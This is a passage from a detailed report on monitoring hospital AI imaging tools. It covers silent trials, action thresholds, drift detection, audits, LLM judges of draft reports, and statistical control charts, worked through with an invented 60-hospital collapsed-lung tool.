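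HTN also reports that the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent panel that the MHRA set up in 2025, is concerned that companies themselves place many of their AI products in Class I, the lowest-risk class. The commission thinks this leaves the products' risks and benefits poorly understood. Such products can appear on a register even though nobody outside the company has examined them.

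Staff can also use a tool on the wrong patients even when the inventory is complete and correct. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a busy general hospital uses an AI tool to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. A child with bleeding inside the skull is scanned, but the tool is not approved for children and does not move the scan up. The radiographer notices the abnormality but says nothing, assuming that the AI will mark the scan as urgent. The radiologist finds it several hours later.

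All five legal fields could have been accurate at this hospital, and an audit of the tool's accuracy in adults would have found nothing wrong. A field for the population served might have exposed the problem, because children's and adults' scans went to the same list. According to the college, the hospital keeps the tool for adults and automatically sends every child's head scan to the top of the list, which requires no change to the AI.

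This case is invented, but in 2022 the American College of Radiology warned about a real AI tool that had failed to detect bleeding in a child's skull. The Royal College of Radiologists cites research in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices, and says regulators do not routinely publish which patients a tool is intended for. It therefore advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the maker of which patients and uses it validated the tool for.

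### Testing before use and silent trials

Once an inventory shows where a tool runs, limits can define what it may do there. British radiation rules already require employers to test equipment before first use, set acceptable performance criteria and specify what they will do if equipment does not meet them. AI that helps read scans now counts as equipment, so the same duties should apply to it. *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* adds that people acting purely as the supplier's service engineers should not do the testing before clinical use. It also says this kind of AI software may support staff but cannot work autonomously.

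A hospital can seldom rely on published evidence instead. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde could have missed unregistered studies, but even a good trial elsewhere would not have tested the device with the hospital's own scanners.

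The first step is to run the tool on stored local images, which is quick and harms nobody. Next comes a silent trial, which the Royal College of Radiologists calls shadow mode. The tool analyses new patients' images as they arrive, but staff do not see its output. In the College's example of a tool for detecting collapsed lungs, reviewers compare the AI's findings with radiologists' reports and examine the disagreements by hand.

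The college also suggests calculating an enhanced detection rate, which is the number of cases the AI caught that the original report missed, divided by all confirmed cases. If a trial confirms 50 collapsed lungs, and the AI caught 3 that the reports had missed, the rate is 6%. The rate measures the possible benefit, since a radiologist could still dismiss the AI's flag. It also leaves out cases that both the radiologist and the AI missed, because the college's method treats their agreement as correct.

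A silent trial can reveal a badly chosen decision threshold before it affects patients. Google's mammography AI was in a silent trial on London images when the team found that it would recall far too many women. Sensitivity is harder to measure when few patients have the condition. At one of the 60 hospitals in the invented example, a three-month trial would cover 5,000 images and about 50 collapsed lungs. If the tool caught 45 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. The trial would measure the share of images flagged far more precisely, at just under 6%, give or take 0.7 percentage points.

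A silent trial also can't show how people behave once they see the output. The radiographer in the paediatric case kept quiet because she trusted the AI, and during a silent trial she would have had no such reason to keep quiet. The college therefore recommends repeating the audit once the tool is live.

The National Commission wants something similar nationally. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a staged authorisation, under which new models would first work under close supervision and tight restrictions. The government has not yet formally responded.

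### Baselines, action thresholds and the power to suspend

The silent trial gives each hospital a baseline for judging later results. The baseline should include the share of images flagged, the rate of disagreement with radiologists and the number of images the tool fails to process, separately for each type of scanner if there are enough images. A new version of the AI or the scanner software can make the baseline obsolete.

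Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, recommends testing each new version of the software on a fixed set of data. Because the data stay the same, any difference in output must come from the software. A fixed set will not reveal changes in patients or equipment, so hospitals also need to test on current cases. Helsedirektoratet advises updating the set when necessary.

An action threshold is the level at which people must respond. It differs from the decision threshold, which determines when the AI flags a patient. In a hypothetical example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement between the AI and radiologists on collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The department would review the affected cases and watch all such findings more closely until it understood the cause. More serious changes could lead it to suspend the tool.

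Such a threshold works only if it is applied to the right cases. In the 60-hospital example, suppose that the radiologists' reports are always correct. The tool disagrees with them on 1,010 of 20,000 images a year at each hospital, or 5.05%, and nearly all of these are false alarms. If the faulty update cuts sensitivity from 90% to 80%, disagreement rises only to 5.15%, too little for any sensible threshold to detect. The hospital should instead set its threshold on disagreement among the images in which radiologists report a collapsed lung, which doubles from 10% to 20%.

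The college asks each department to name a person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. That person, or a deputy on duty, should also be able to suspend the tool without waiting for a meeting. If only a monthly committee can suspend it, the tool may read more than 1,600 images before the committee meets. Staff lose the tool's help during a suspension, so the hospital should decide in advance how they will work without it.

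### One national limit or many local ones

A single national limit is easy to understand and enforce. It also protects patients from a hospital that measures poor performance in its silent trial and then accepts that performance as normal. If a tool catches 70% of collapsed lungs on its first day and still catches 70% two years later, it has never crossed a limit based on its own baseline. A national limit helps small hospitals too, because they have too few cases to work out a sound limit themselves.

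But a national limit on the wrong quantity can do harm. In the Swiss study, a single decision threshold caused the AI to miss a much larger share of cancers on Philips machines than on the others. Flag rates also vary for legitimate reasons. A trauma centre sees more collapsed lungs than a small district hospital, so a national ceiling on flags could lead the centre to raise its threshold and miss patients.

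The Royal College of Radiologists prefers departments to set their own audit frequency, sample sizes and action thresholds according to clinical risk. British radiation law makes the employer responsible for the performance criteria, but government guidance allows employers to adopt criteria set by professional bodies.

A national minimum for sensitivity makes sense because patients everywhere have the same interest in a tool that finds collapsed lungs, but it should allow for the margin of error at small sites. Decision thresholds and expected flag rates should be set locally because they depend on each site's scanners and patients. A hospital that can't reach the national minimum with any workable threshold should not use the tool.

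### A plan for the 60 hospitals

The numbers below apply to the invented X-ray tool and would differ for another product.

1. The maker keeps a shared register with one row for each installation. It holds the five legal fields, with full dates and past versions, as well as the local threshold, X-ray machines, any foundation model and patients served. Hospitals correct their rows within a week of a change, and the regulator can read the register at any time.

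2. Each hospital obtains written confirmation of the patients for whom the maker validated the tool. If that means adults only, children's images go to a separate list that radiologists read first.

3. The first ten hospitals run silent trials for three months. Together they see about 500 collapsed lungs, enough to measure overall sensitivity to within about three percentage points. If the results are good, the other 50 can run shorter trials to set their thresholds and baseline flag rates.

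4. Each hospital names a person who can suspend the tool, and a deputy for nights and weekends.

5. The hospitals and the maker agree on these action thresholds before the tool goes live:

| Measure | Expected | Action threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at one hospital in a month | About 98 | Below 70 or above 125 | The hospital looks for changes in scanners, software or patients |
| Flags at one hospital in a week | About 22 | 45 or more | The named person suspends the tool and calls the maker |
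| Share of confirmed cases missed at one hospital over three months | 10% | More than 25% | The named person suspends the tool until experts have reviewed the cases |
| Share of confirmed cases missed at all 60 hospitals in a month | 10% | More than 13% | The maker investigates and alerts every hospital and the regulator |

6. Before a new version goes live, each hospital runs it on the same stored images as the old one and records a new baseline.

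The faulty update would raise the share of missed cases to 20% at every hospital. That is below the 25% limit for a single hospital but well above the 13% limit for all 60 combined, so only the combined figures would reliably reveal the fault. A scanner upgrade that tripled one hospital's flags would barely change the combined figures but would cross that hospital's weekly limit within days. The new trauma unit would produce about 112 flags a month, which is rightly within the local limits because the tool would still be working properly.

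The main burden of a trial is the time it takes from radiologists. A three-month trial at one hospital would produce about 250 disagreements for them to review, or roughly 20 a week. Full trials at all 60 hospitals would produce about 15,000, so only the first ten would be asked to run them.

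## Measuring performance at each site

The action thresholds for the 60 hospitals depend on two kinds of measurement. A hospital can count flags as soon as the tool produces them. To measure the share of collapsed lungs the tool misses, the hospital also needs a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of whether each patient had a collapsed lung. That evidence is usually available later than the flags, covers fewer patients and contains errors.

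### Where the truth comes from and when it arrives

The Royal College of Radiologists would ideally compare an AI tool's output with pathology results or the patient's final outcome, but it also accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. How long the outcome takes to become known depends on the disease. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within days, while the test of Google's mammography AI on NHS records counted cancers found up to 39 months after screening. Even a radiologist's report can be slow. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that 330,000 UK X-rays had been waiting more than 30 days for one.

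Many patients never have the test that would show whether an AI tool was right about them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive care records in which a result exists only if a clinician ordered the relevant blood test, within 24 hours for some heart markers. Doctors tend to test the patients they are worried about, so a tool's accuracy among tested patients may differ from its accuracy among all patients. The paper finds that correcting only for this selection can still give a misleading estimate of performance at a new hospital if its patients differ from those in the original data. The same problem arises when chest X-ray tools are checked against CT scans. The study of four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, for example, included only patients who had also had a CT.

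Radiologists' reports cover nearly everyone but are less reliable. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels based on 650 chest X-rays with labels based on the written reports. Two people reading the images marked fluid around the lungs in 18.8% and 17.5% of cases, while two others reading the reports marked it in only 14.2% and 14.3%. For collapsed lungs, the image readers marked 5 and 7 cases, and 4 remained after the team resolved their disagreements. The report readers marked 7 and 8. A hospital that scored its tool against 8 cases when only 4 were real could wrongly record several misses.

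### The collapsed-lung audit

The Royal College of Radiologists' collapsed-lung audit begins in the silent trial and continues in live use. During live use, the department also checks emergency department notes to see whether doctors there recognise more collapsed lungs before the radiologist's report arrives.

The simple version of the audit collects every X-ray the tool flagged over a set period. A reviewer compares each one with the original report and decides whether the flag was right. This gives the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. The audit can't measure missed cases, because nobody reviews the unflagged images.

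The in-depth version has four steps:

1. Software searches the radiologists' reports for mentions of a collapsed lung and discards denials such as "no pneumothorax".
2. The department matches each report to the AI's output. This sorts the images into four groups: both positive, both negative, positive only for the AI, and positive only in the report.
3. Expert radiologists examine the disagreements and decide which side was right.
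4. The department calculates sensitivity, specificity and predictive values from the corrected counts.

Without the expert review, a collapsed lung that the AI found and the radiologist missed would count as a false alarm. But cases that both missed still go uncounted, so the tool's measured sensitivity is too high.

The college does not require expert review to detect a change over time. A department can compare raw agreement rates between audits, provided it uses the same method each time. The search software will misread some reports, but this barely affects the trend if the error rate stays steady. However, a new report template could change how many reports the software matches even if the AI stays the same. For NHS trusts without such software, the college suggests reviewing a smaller sample by hand.

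The college's example of a trigger is a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8%. At a single hospital among the 60, with about 50 collapsed lungs in three months, disagreements would rise from one or two to four. That is a good reason to look at the four cases but weak evidence that the tool has become worse.

### Which signals catch which failures

At each of the 60 hospitals, the tool normally flags 5.85% of images. Suppose a scanner upgrade makes the tool mistake more healthy lungs for collapsed ones, and its specificity falls from 95% to 90%. It would then flag 10.8% of images. A hospital reads about 385 images a week, so it would get about 42 flags instead of 22 or 23, and staff could notice the problem within about a week.

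Suppose instead that sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The flag rate drops only to 5.75%, because 1 image in 100 shows a collapsed lung and the tool misses an additional tenth of those. If the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, it needs about 340,000 images, or 17 years of work.

The table applies the same test to other signals at one hospital, assuming that radiologists' reports are correct.

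| Signal | Specificity falls to 90% | Sensitivity falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all images flagged | Rises from 5.85% to 10.8%: within a week | Falls from 5.85% to 5.75%: 17 years |
| Share of flags that are right | Falls from 15% to 8%: three to four weeks | Falls from 15% to 14%: about three years |
| Share of reported cases that the tool missed | Stays at 10% | Rises from 10% to 20%: four to five months |
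| Missed cases among unflagged images | Almost unchanged | Rise from 1 in 940 to 1 in 470: about 8,500 re-read images |

A hospital can therefore detect a surge in false alarms from flag counts, but it needs confirmed cases to detect a rise in misses. Matching flags to existing reports takes much less work than re-reading images. A radiologist who re-read 20 unflagged images every working day would find one missed case about every nine weeks. Combining data from all 60 hospitals would shorten every wait in the table.

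The number of flags and the share that are correct can together suggest the cause of a change. If a new trauma unit doubles the number of patients with collapsed lungs, flags rise and the share that are correct rises from 15% to 27%. If the AI loses specificity, flags also rise, but the share that are correct falls from 15% to 8%.

These totals can still hide a failure in one group of patients, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns. A hospital should at least keep separate counts for each scanner and for adults and children, although it will then take longer to gather enough cases from each group to draw a conclusion.

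### Alarms based on the images

A hospital can also monitor what goes into the tool. The simplest input-drift detectors compare information stored with each image, such as the patient's sex or the angle of the X-ray. Others use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and compare the features of a recent batch with those of a reference batch. Guan and colleagues describe one method that trains a classifier to tell the two batches apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the detector has found no change.

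Another common method, maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between the average features of the two batches. Software then shuffles the images into two random groups many times and measures the distance each time. If the shuffled groups almost never differ as much as the real batches, the detector raises an alarm.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tried this approach on 239,235 chest X-rays from three hospital sites in Mississauga, Canada. A detector that combined image features with the AI's outputs picked up the arrival of Covid-19, after a delay, even though the AI's average AUROC over 14 conditions barely changed. Kore and colleagues see this as an argument for monitoring inputs, since the alarm would prompt a hospital to re-test its tool on the new patients. But the result also shows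 that the detector can raise an alarm when measured accuracy has not fallen.

The detectors also need many images. The one that Kore and colleagues tested never detected an increase in the share of male patients with batches of 500, and with batches of 4,000 it did so only once the increase reached 40%. One of the 60 hospitals would take about ten weeks to read 4,000 images. The detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 the increase had to reach 30%, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

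In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether such alarms track harm. They altered 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise, and ran two public AI models on the altered images. An alarm based on the models' internal features went off for 97% of the alterations, while an alarm based on their outputs went off for 52%. They then changed the internal features in ways that could not affect the outputs. In all six of these harmless tests, the feature alarm went off and the output alarm did not.

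They also tried to predict how much damage each alteration did, measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The average shift in the models' predicted probabilities forecast this damage with less than half the error of a simple baseline, while the feature signals did no better than the baseline. However, a feature signal best predicted the loss of ability to rank patients and the loss of accuracy at a fixed threshold. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it wants to detect before it chooses an alarm.

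The alterations were artificial, and both models fell below the team's preset minimum performance even on the original images. However, two better models showed the same contrast between feature and output alarms on harmless changes, so poor models are unlikely to explain it. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* also reports that changes in the input images did not always reduce accuracy. An alarm triggered by changes in the images is a good reason to check the scanner and audit extra cases, but not to suspend the tool.

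### Estimating accuracy without the truth

Other methods try to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled cases. Importance weighting starts with old cases for which the hospital knows the correct answer and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Suppose a tool is wrong on 10% of images from portable X-ray machines and 4% of other images, and portable images grow from 10% to 30% of all images. The estimated error rate rises from 4.6% to 5.8%.

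This works only if the relation between input and truth has stayed the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this assumption as common to such methods. If a faulty detector in the portable machines raises their error rate to 20%, the true overall rate is 8.8%, but the estimate stays at 5.8% because the fault does not appear in the old cases.

Confidence-based methods estimate performance from the tool's own scores. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two. One treats a fall in average confidence as an equal fall in accuracy, and the other counts every case below a chosen confidence level as an error. If the scores are true probabilities, a hospital can also estimate the number of misses by adding up the scores of the unflagged images. At one of the 60 hospitals, 18,830 unflagged images with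 an average score of 0.106% would imply 20 missed collapsed lungs.

Estimates based on a tool's own scores can miss a failure, because a failing tool can still give confident scores. If an update makes the tool give very low scores to small collapsed lungs, the number of misses rises while the estimated number falls. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that estimates based on average confidence tend to be too optimistic when conditions change. That evidence comes from radar, but hospitals that rely on such estimates face the same risk.

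A second AI model can instead learn to predict where the first makes errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) bases an alarm on such a model. The model does not need to predict the size of each error as long as it can separate the worst cases from the best. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to know without new labels whether the alarm still works after conditions change. Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version but did not treat the result as a fair test of the method, because their error models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in errors.

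These estimates seem most useful for deciding which cases radiologists should check. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) chooses the cases whose labels would most reduce the uncertainty in its estimate. It assumes gradual change, so it suits an ageing population better than a sudden update.

### When no human reads the image

The collapsed-lung audit relies on a radiologist reading every image, but some companies want to remove that step for images that the AI classifies as normal. According to Nash and colleagues, the company Oxipit has a CE mark for software that reports such chest X-rays on its own. British radiation rules still require a human to sign each report.

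Without a human report, there is nothing to compare the AI's result with. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal. They doubt that incident reports would be enough, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

Random checks find few errors when the condition is rare. If no radiologist routinely read the unflagged images at one of the 60 hospitals, checking a random 5% of them would mean reading about 940 images a year. On average, the check would find one missed collapsed lung a year, or two after the faulty update. That difference is too small to reveal the fault. Random checks should find errors more often in software that rules out every kind of abnormality, because more images contain something it could miss.

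Makers may also set a tool to flag far more images before letting it work alone. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which tools had sensitivity above 99% but specificity between 28% and 67%. If the invented tool had 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity, only about 1 in 5,000 unflagged images would show a collapsed lung. Patients would be safer, but radiologists would have to re-read even more images to check that the tool still worked.

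A hospital can find more errors by sampling the images where they are most likely. Suppose that the tenth of unflagged images with the highest scores contains 16 of the 20 misses. Re-reading 500 images from that tenth would find about four misses, while re-reading 500 chosen at random from all unflagged images would find one about half the time. The hospital must still check some low-scoring images, because a faulty update could give low scores to real cases. It can also search later records for patients who had a "normal" X-ray and needed treatment for a collapsed lung within days.

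### When human checking becomes lax

A radiologist who signs every report can still become less careful in checking them. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, attribute part of people's over-reliance on AI to a decline in vigilance. As countermeasures, they list recording how often staff overrule the AI, displaying its confidence, and adding friction before staff can accept an answer. They found none of these in use in endocrinology, so there is little evidence of how well they work there.

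Lax checking also distorts the audit. Suppose radiologists trust the collapsed-lung tool so much that they overlook half of the cases it fails to flag. Out of 200 cases a year, the tool catches 180, and the radiologists report only 10 of the 20 it misses. The audited sensitivity is then 180 out of 190, or 95%, instead of the true 90%, so the tool appears to have improved because the radiologists are paying less attention.

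After the faulty update, the tool catches 160 cases and misses 40, but only 20 of the misses appear in the reports. The audit now finds a sensitivity of 89%, close to the validated 90%, although the true figure is 80%.

The share of flags that radiologists reject is only a partial check. It should be about 85% at each of the 60 hospitals. If it falls to 60%, the tool may have become more precise, or radiologists may be accepting wrong flags. To find out which, the hospital can ask a second radiologist to read a random sample of images without seeing the AI's output. The sample must include unflagged images to show whether radiologists are overlooking cases in them.

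The Royal College of Radiologists also recommends training in which staff practise overruling wrong AI results away from real patients. A hospital could record how many of the wrong results each group catches and repeat the exercise every year. The exercise would probably overstate how many errors staff catch in real work, since people who know they are in an exercise tend to look harder.

### Free-text reports and AI judges

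Performance is harder to measure when the AI writes text instead of raising a flag. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted breakthrough status to First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). This status speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced in November that Harrison.ai's report-drafting software had received the same status.

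A draft report can leave out a collapsed lung, put it on the wrong side or describe one that isn't there. A hospital can count how often radiologists edit the drafts. But a radiologist who signs without reading makes no edits, so a low count may mean either good drafts or poor checking.

Experts cannot read every draft twice, so developers increasingly use other language models as judges to score each text against written criteria. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, warn in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that such judges tend to favour longer answers and their own writing. They recommend using a judge from a different model family and regularly comparing its scores with experts' scores on the same cases. The experts' scores are also an imperfect standard, since two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more, according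 to the same paper.

The FDA is paying for a large test of this approach on radiology reports. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an 18-month contract that took effect on 22 June 2026. Cognita will have several language models grade both human and AI reports on about 1 million exams, and radiologists will review serious disagreements. Studies with human readers usually cover only a few hundred cases, too few to reveal problems with rare diseases or particular scanners.

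Cognita builds on its earlier system, GREEN, which looks for clinically important differences between an AI draft and a radiologist's report. A hospital cannot make that comparison unless a radiologist has written an independent report. Cognita also has a commercial interest in the result. Its parent company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, sells an AI reporting platform that thousands of radiologists already use, according to Imaging Technology News' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Introduces AI-Native Reporting Platform Built for Radiology Workflows* (2026).

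Using several AI models as judges reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but not of errors the models share. Fang, Johnston and colleagues used five AI models to check an FDA-cleared product that looks for bleeding in the brain (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025). Akshay Chaudhari, who leads the Cognita project, was one of the researchers. The product was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of those scans, but all five agreed with its wrong answer on the other 138. Many of these scans showed very small bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding.

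The extra models also raised false alarms. When 5% of patients had a bleed, checking the scans that the product had cleared improved its accuracy by only 0.41%, while 1.4% of cases were false alarms.

Those models examined images rather than text, so the share of errors common to every model may differ for a jury of language models. If it were the same, and 5% of a million draft reports contained a serious error, the jury would unanimously approve nearly 12,000 faulty reports. Sending only disagreements to radiologists would miss all of them. Radiologists should therefore also read a random sample of the reports that every judge approved and check them against the original images.

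## Telling real drift from chance, at one site and across all of them

Each of the 60 hospitals in the invented example sees about 17 collapsed lungs a month, and a tool that works as validated misses one or two of them. By chance alone, it will miss four or more in about one month out of twelve. Even if all 60 tools are sound, about five of them will miss that many in any given month. If a hospital suspended its tool after four misses, it would usually be reacting to chance, but always blaming chance would lead it to overlook a real failure.

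Control charts, which began in factories, deal with this by showing how much a figure can vary by chance. Hospitals seldom use them. In *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) cite a review that found only 6% of 1,488 charts used by 30 English hospital boards showed any limits for chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues that AI monitoring should consist of formal statistical tests, because rough averages have no known error rate.

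### Control charts at one hospital

The simplest control chart for yes-or-no results is the p-chart. It plots the share of cases with an event in each period, around a centre line at the expected rate p. With n cases in a period, the usual limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For the collapsed-lung tool, the event is a miss and p is 10%. With 50 confirmed cases in a quarter, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points and the upper limit is 22.7%, so the alarm goes off at 12 misses. If the faulty update doubles the miss rate to 20%, the alarm has only about a 30% chance of going off at the hospital in any one quarter.

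Extra rules make the chart more sensitive. Neuburger and colleagues also count a signal when two out of three consecutive points lie more than two standard errors from the centre line, or when eight in a row fall on the same side of it. But the chart still treats each period mostly separately, and a small, lasting change is easier to detect by accumulating evidence from successive cases.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does this. After each confirmed case, the hospital updates a running score S:

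S(new) = max(0, S(old) + w)

The weight w depends on how much better the latest result fits a failing tool than a sound one. A miss is twice as likely at a 20% miss rate as at 10%, so it adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69. A correct flag is slightly less likely if the tool is failing, so it adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12. About six correct flags cancel one miss. Here is a run of ten cases:

| Case | Result | Change | Score |
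|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | −0.12 | 0 (cannot go below zero) |
| 2 | Missed | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Caught | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| 4 | Caught | −0.12 | 0.45 |
| 5 | Missed | +0.69 | 1.14 |
| 6 | Missed | +0.69 | 1.83 |
| 7 | Caught | −0.12 | 1.71 |
| 8 | Caught | −0.12 | 1.59 |
| 9 | Missed | +0.69 | 2.28 |
| 10 | Caught | −0.12 | 2.16 |

The hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit it chose in advance. These four misses in ten cases would not reach a limit of 5.5, but eight misses in a row would. A sound tool would set off a false alarm about once in 10,000 cases, or once every 50 years at one hospital. A tool whose miss rate had doubled would set off the alarm after about 110 cases on average, which would take between six and seven months.

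The floor at zero keeps a good record from delaying the detection of a later failure. Without it, a year of normal results would lower the score to about −7, and if the tool then began to fail, the score would take roughly 165 more cases to return to zero.

Neuburger and colleagues compared the CUSUM with the p-chart and with a moving average that gives recent cases more weight. They set all three charts to raise false alarms at about the same low rate. When the rate of an event rose from 1% to 3% of cases, the CUSUM signalled after 320 cases on average, the moving average after 350 and the p-chart after 600. In real data on deaths after bowel cancer surgery at one hospital, the CUSUM signalled in month 9, the moving average in month 12 and the p-chart in month 13.

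For a rise from 10% to 20%, which matches the faulty update, they report that the CUSUM needs about 70 cases to detect the change and the p-chart about 200, with one false alarm per 9,800 cases. The figure of 70 looks too low. Standard approximations give about 110 at that false alarm rate, and 70 would fit a limit set low enough to produce several times as many false alarms. Even at 110 cases, the CUSUM detects the rise much sooner than the p-chart. But its score means little to a clinician, whereas a p-chart shows the miss rate itself, so a hospital may want to display both.

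### Comparing hospitals of different sizes

A chart of one hospital over time cannot show whether its tool was worse than other hospitals' from the start. To find that out, a regulator has to compare hospitals. A league table is a poor way to do this because small hospitals end up at the top and bottom by chance.

A funnel plot puts the number of cases on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the standard, and the limits on either side of it narrow as the number of cases grows, which gives the plot its shape. Suppose that three hospitals of different sizes each measure a sensitivity of 84%, against a standard of 90%:

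| Confirmed cases | Standard error | Lower limit (three standard errors) | Distance of 84% from the standard | Distance after allowing for ordinary differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 77.3% | 1.4 standard errors | 1.3 |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 83.6% | 2.8 standard errors | 2.1 |
| 800 | 1.1 points | 86.8% | 5.7 standard errors | 2.7 |

The result is unremarkable at the smallest hospital and far outside the limits at the largest.

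The last column deals with overdispersion, which means that hospitals differ by more than chance can explain (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012, *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*). Some of this variation may reflect poor care, but some comes from differences in the patients each hospital treats, known as case mix. For example, a trauma centre may see larger collapsed lungs, which are easier to spot, than a district hospital does. The paper describes the same difficulty with family doctors. After Harold Shipman murdered more than 200 of his patients, a pilot study tested whether death rates could be used to detect such a doctor. Many innocent doctors also stood out because they looked after elderly people in care homes.

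Adjusting for the recorded differences between patients helps but rarely removes all the extra variation. A hierarchical model therefore assumes that each hospital has its own true level, and that these levels are spread around the overall average with a standard deviation τ. The distance from the standard becomes

z = (result − standard) / √(s² + τ²)

where s is the standard error from chance alone. The last column of the table uses a τ of 2 percentage points. At the large hospital, 84% is now 2.7 units from the standard, still worth a look but no longer an alarm at three.

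The choice of τ involves a judgement about how much variation to tolerate. If ten hospitals have badly set tools, their results widen the spread, and bad results may then count as ordinary. Spiegelhalter and colleagues reduce this risk by pulling the most extreme results inwards before estimating the spread. Whether a hospital falls outside the limits can also depend on how the model allows for the extra variation. One example is Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust where investigators later found serious failures. In Spiegelhalter and colleagues' data on deaths after emergency admission in 2006, the trust lay outside the 99.8% limits when the model added a fixed amount of variation for every trust, but inside them when the model multiplied each trust's chance variation by a common factor.

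Hierarchical models also give better estimates for small hospitals by drawing each result towards the average, a correction called shrinkage. With the same τ, a measured sensitivity of 80% from 50 cases becomes an estimate of about 88%, while 80% from 800 cases becomes 82%. The small hospital's figure moves further because it is based on fewer cases. Shrinkage protects a hospital from being judged on bad luck, but it also makes a small hospital with a real problem look nearly normal for a long time.

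Shrinkage is especially useful for baselines. In 2004, the British government set each hospital trust a target for cutting infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, based on its count in a single year. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in the year before its baseline year, 23 in the baseline year, and 40, 41, 38 and 17 in the next four. The trust missed its target in three of those four years, largely because its baseline year had been lucky. A silent trial of an AI tool could mislead a hospital in the same way. If the tool happens to catch 48 of the 50 collapsed lungs in the trial, the hospital will record a baseline of 96%, and a normal 90% will later look like drift.

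Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend running two kinds of CUSUM for each hospital, one against its own baseline and one against the whole group. For stroke deaths at Mid Staffordshire, both kinds gave an early warning in the same quarter and a full alarm two quarters later. Only the comparison with the group would expose an AI tool that had always worked badly at one site.

### Pooled charts and separate charts

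How quickly the 60 hospitals can detect a fall in sensitivity depends on how many of them it affects. The calculations below use the normal approximation, which treats the number of misses as if it followed a bell curve. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall), the number of confirmed cases needed is

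n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

One hospital takes about four months to see 69 collapsed lungs, while all 60 hospitals together see that many in two days. If an update harms every copy at once, pooling the results cuts the wait to two days, plus the time hospitals need to confirm the cases.

The approximation is a little rough with so few misses. In practice, the hospital would raise the alarm at 12 misses out of 69, which gives a false alarm rate of 4% and a power of about 75%.

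Pooling doesn't help if only one hospital's tool gets worse. The combined sensitivity then falls from 90% to 89.8%, while the standard error of a monthly figure based on 1,000 cases is about 0.95 points. The drop is so small compared with that error that the same test would need about 17 years of pooled data to detect it.

A regulator could instead test every hospital separately, but would have to run many more tests. Each hospital completes about three blocks of 69 cases a year, so the 60 hospitals complete about 174 blocks. At a 5% false alarm rate, that gives about nine false alarms a year even if every tool works perfectly. Raising the limit to three standard errors cuts this to roughly one every five to ten years. But to keep an 80% chance of catching a real fall, each hospital then needs about 153 cases, which takes nine months.

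| What the regulator tests | Cases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 hospitals pooled, 5% test | 69 | 2 days |
| 12 hospitals with the same scanner, pooled, 5% test | 69 | 10 to 11 days |
| One hospital, 5% test | 69 | 4 months |
| One hospital, CUSUM with a limit of 5.5 | About 110 on average | 6 to 7 months |
| One hospital, three standard errors | 153 | 9 months |

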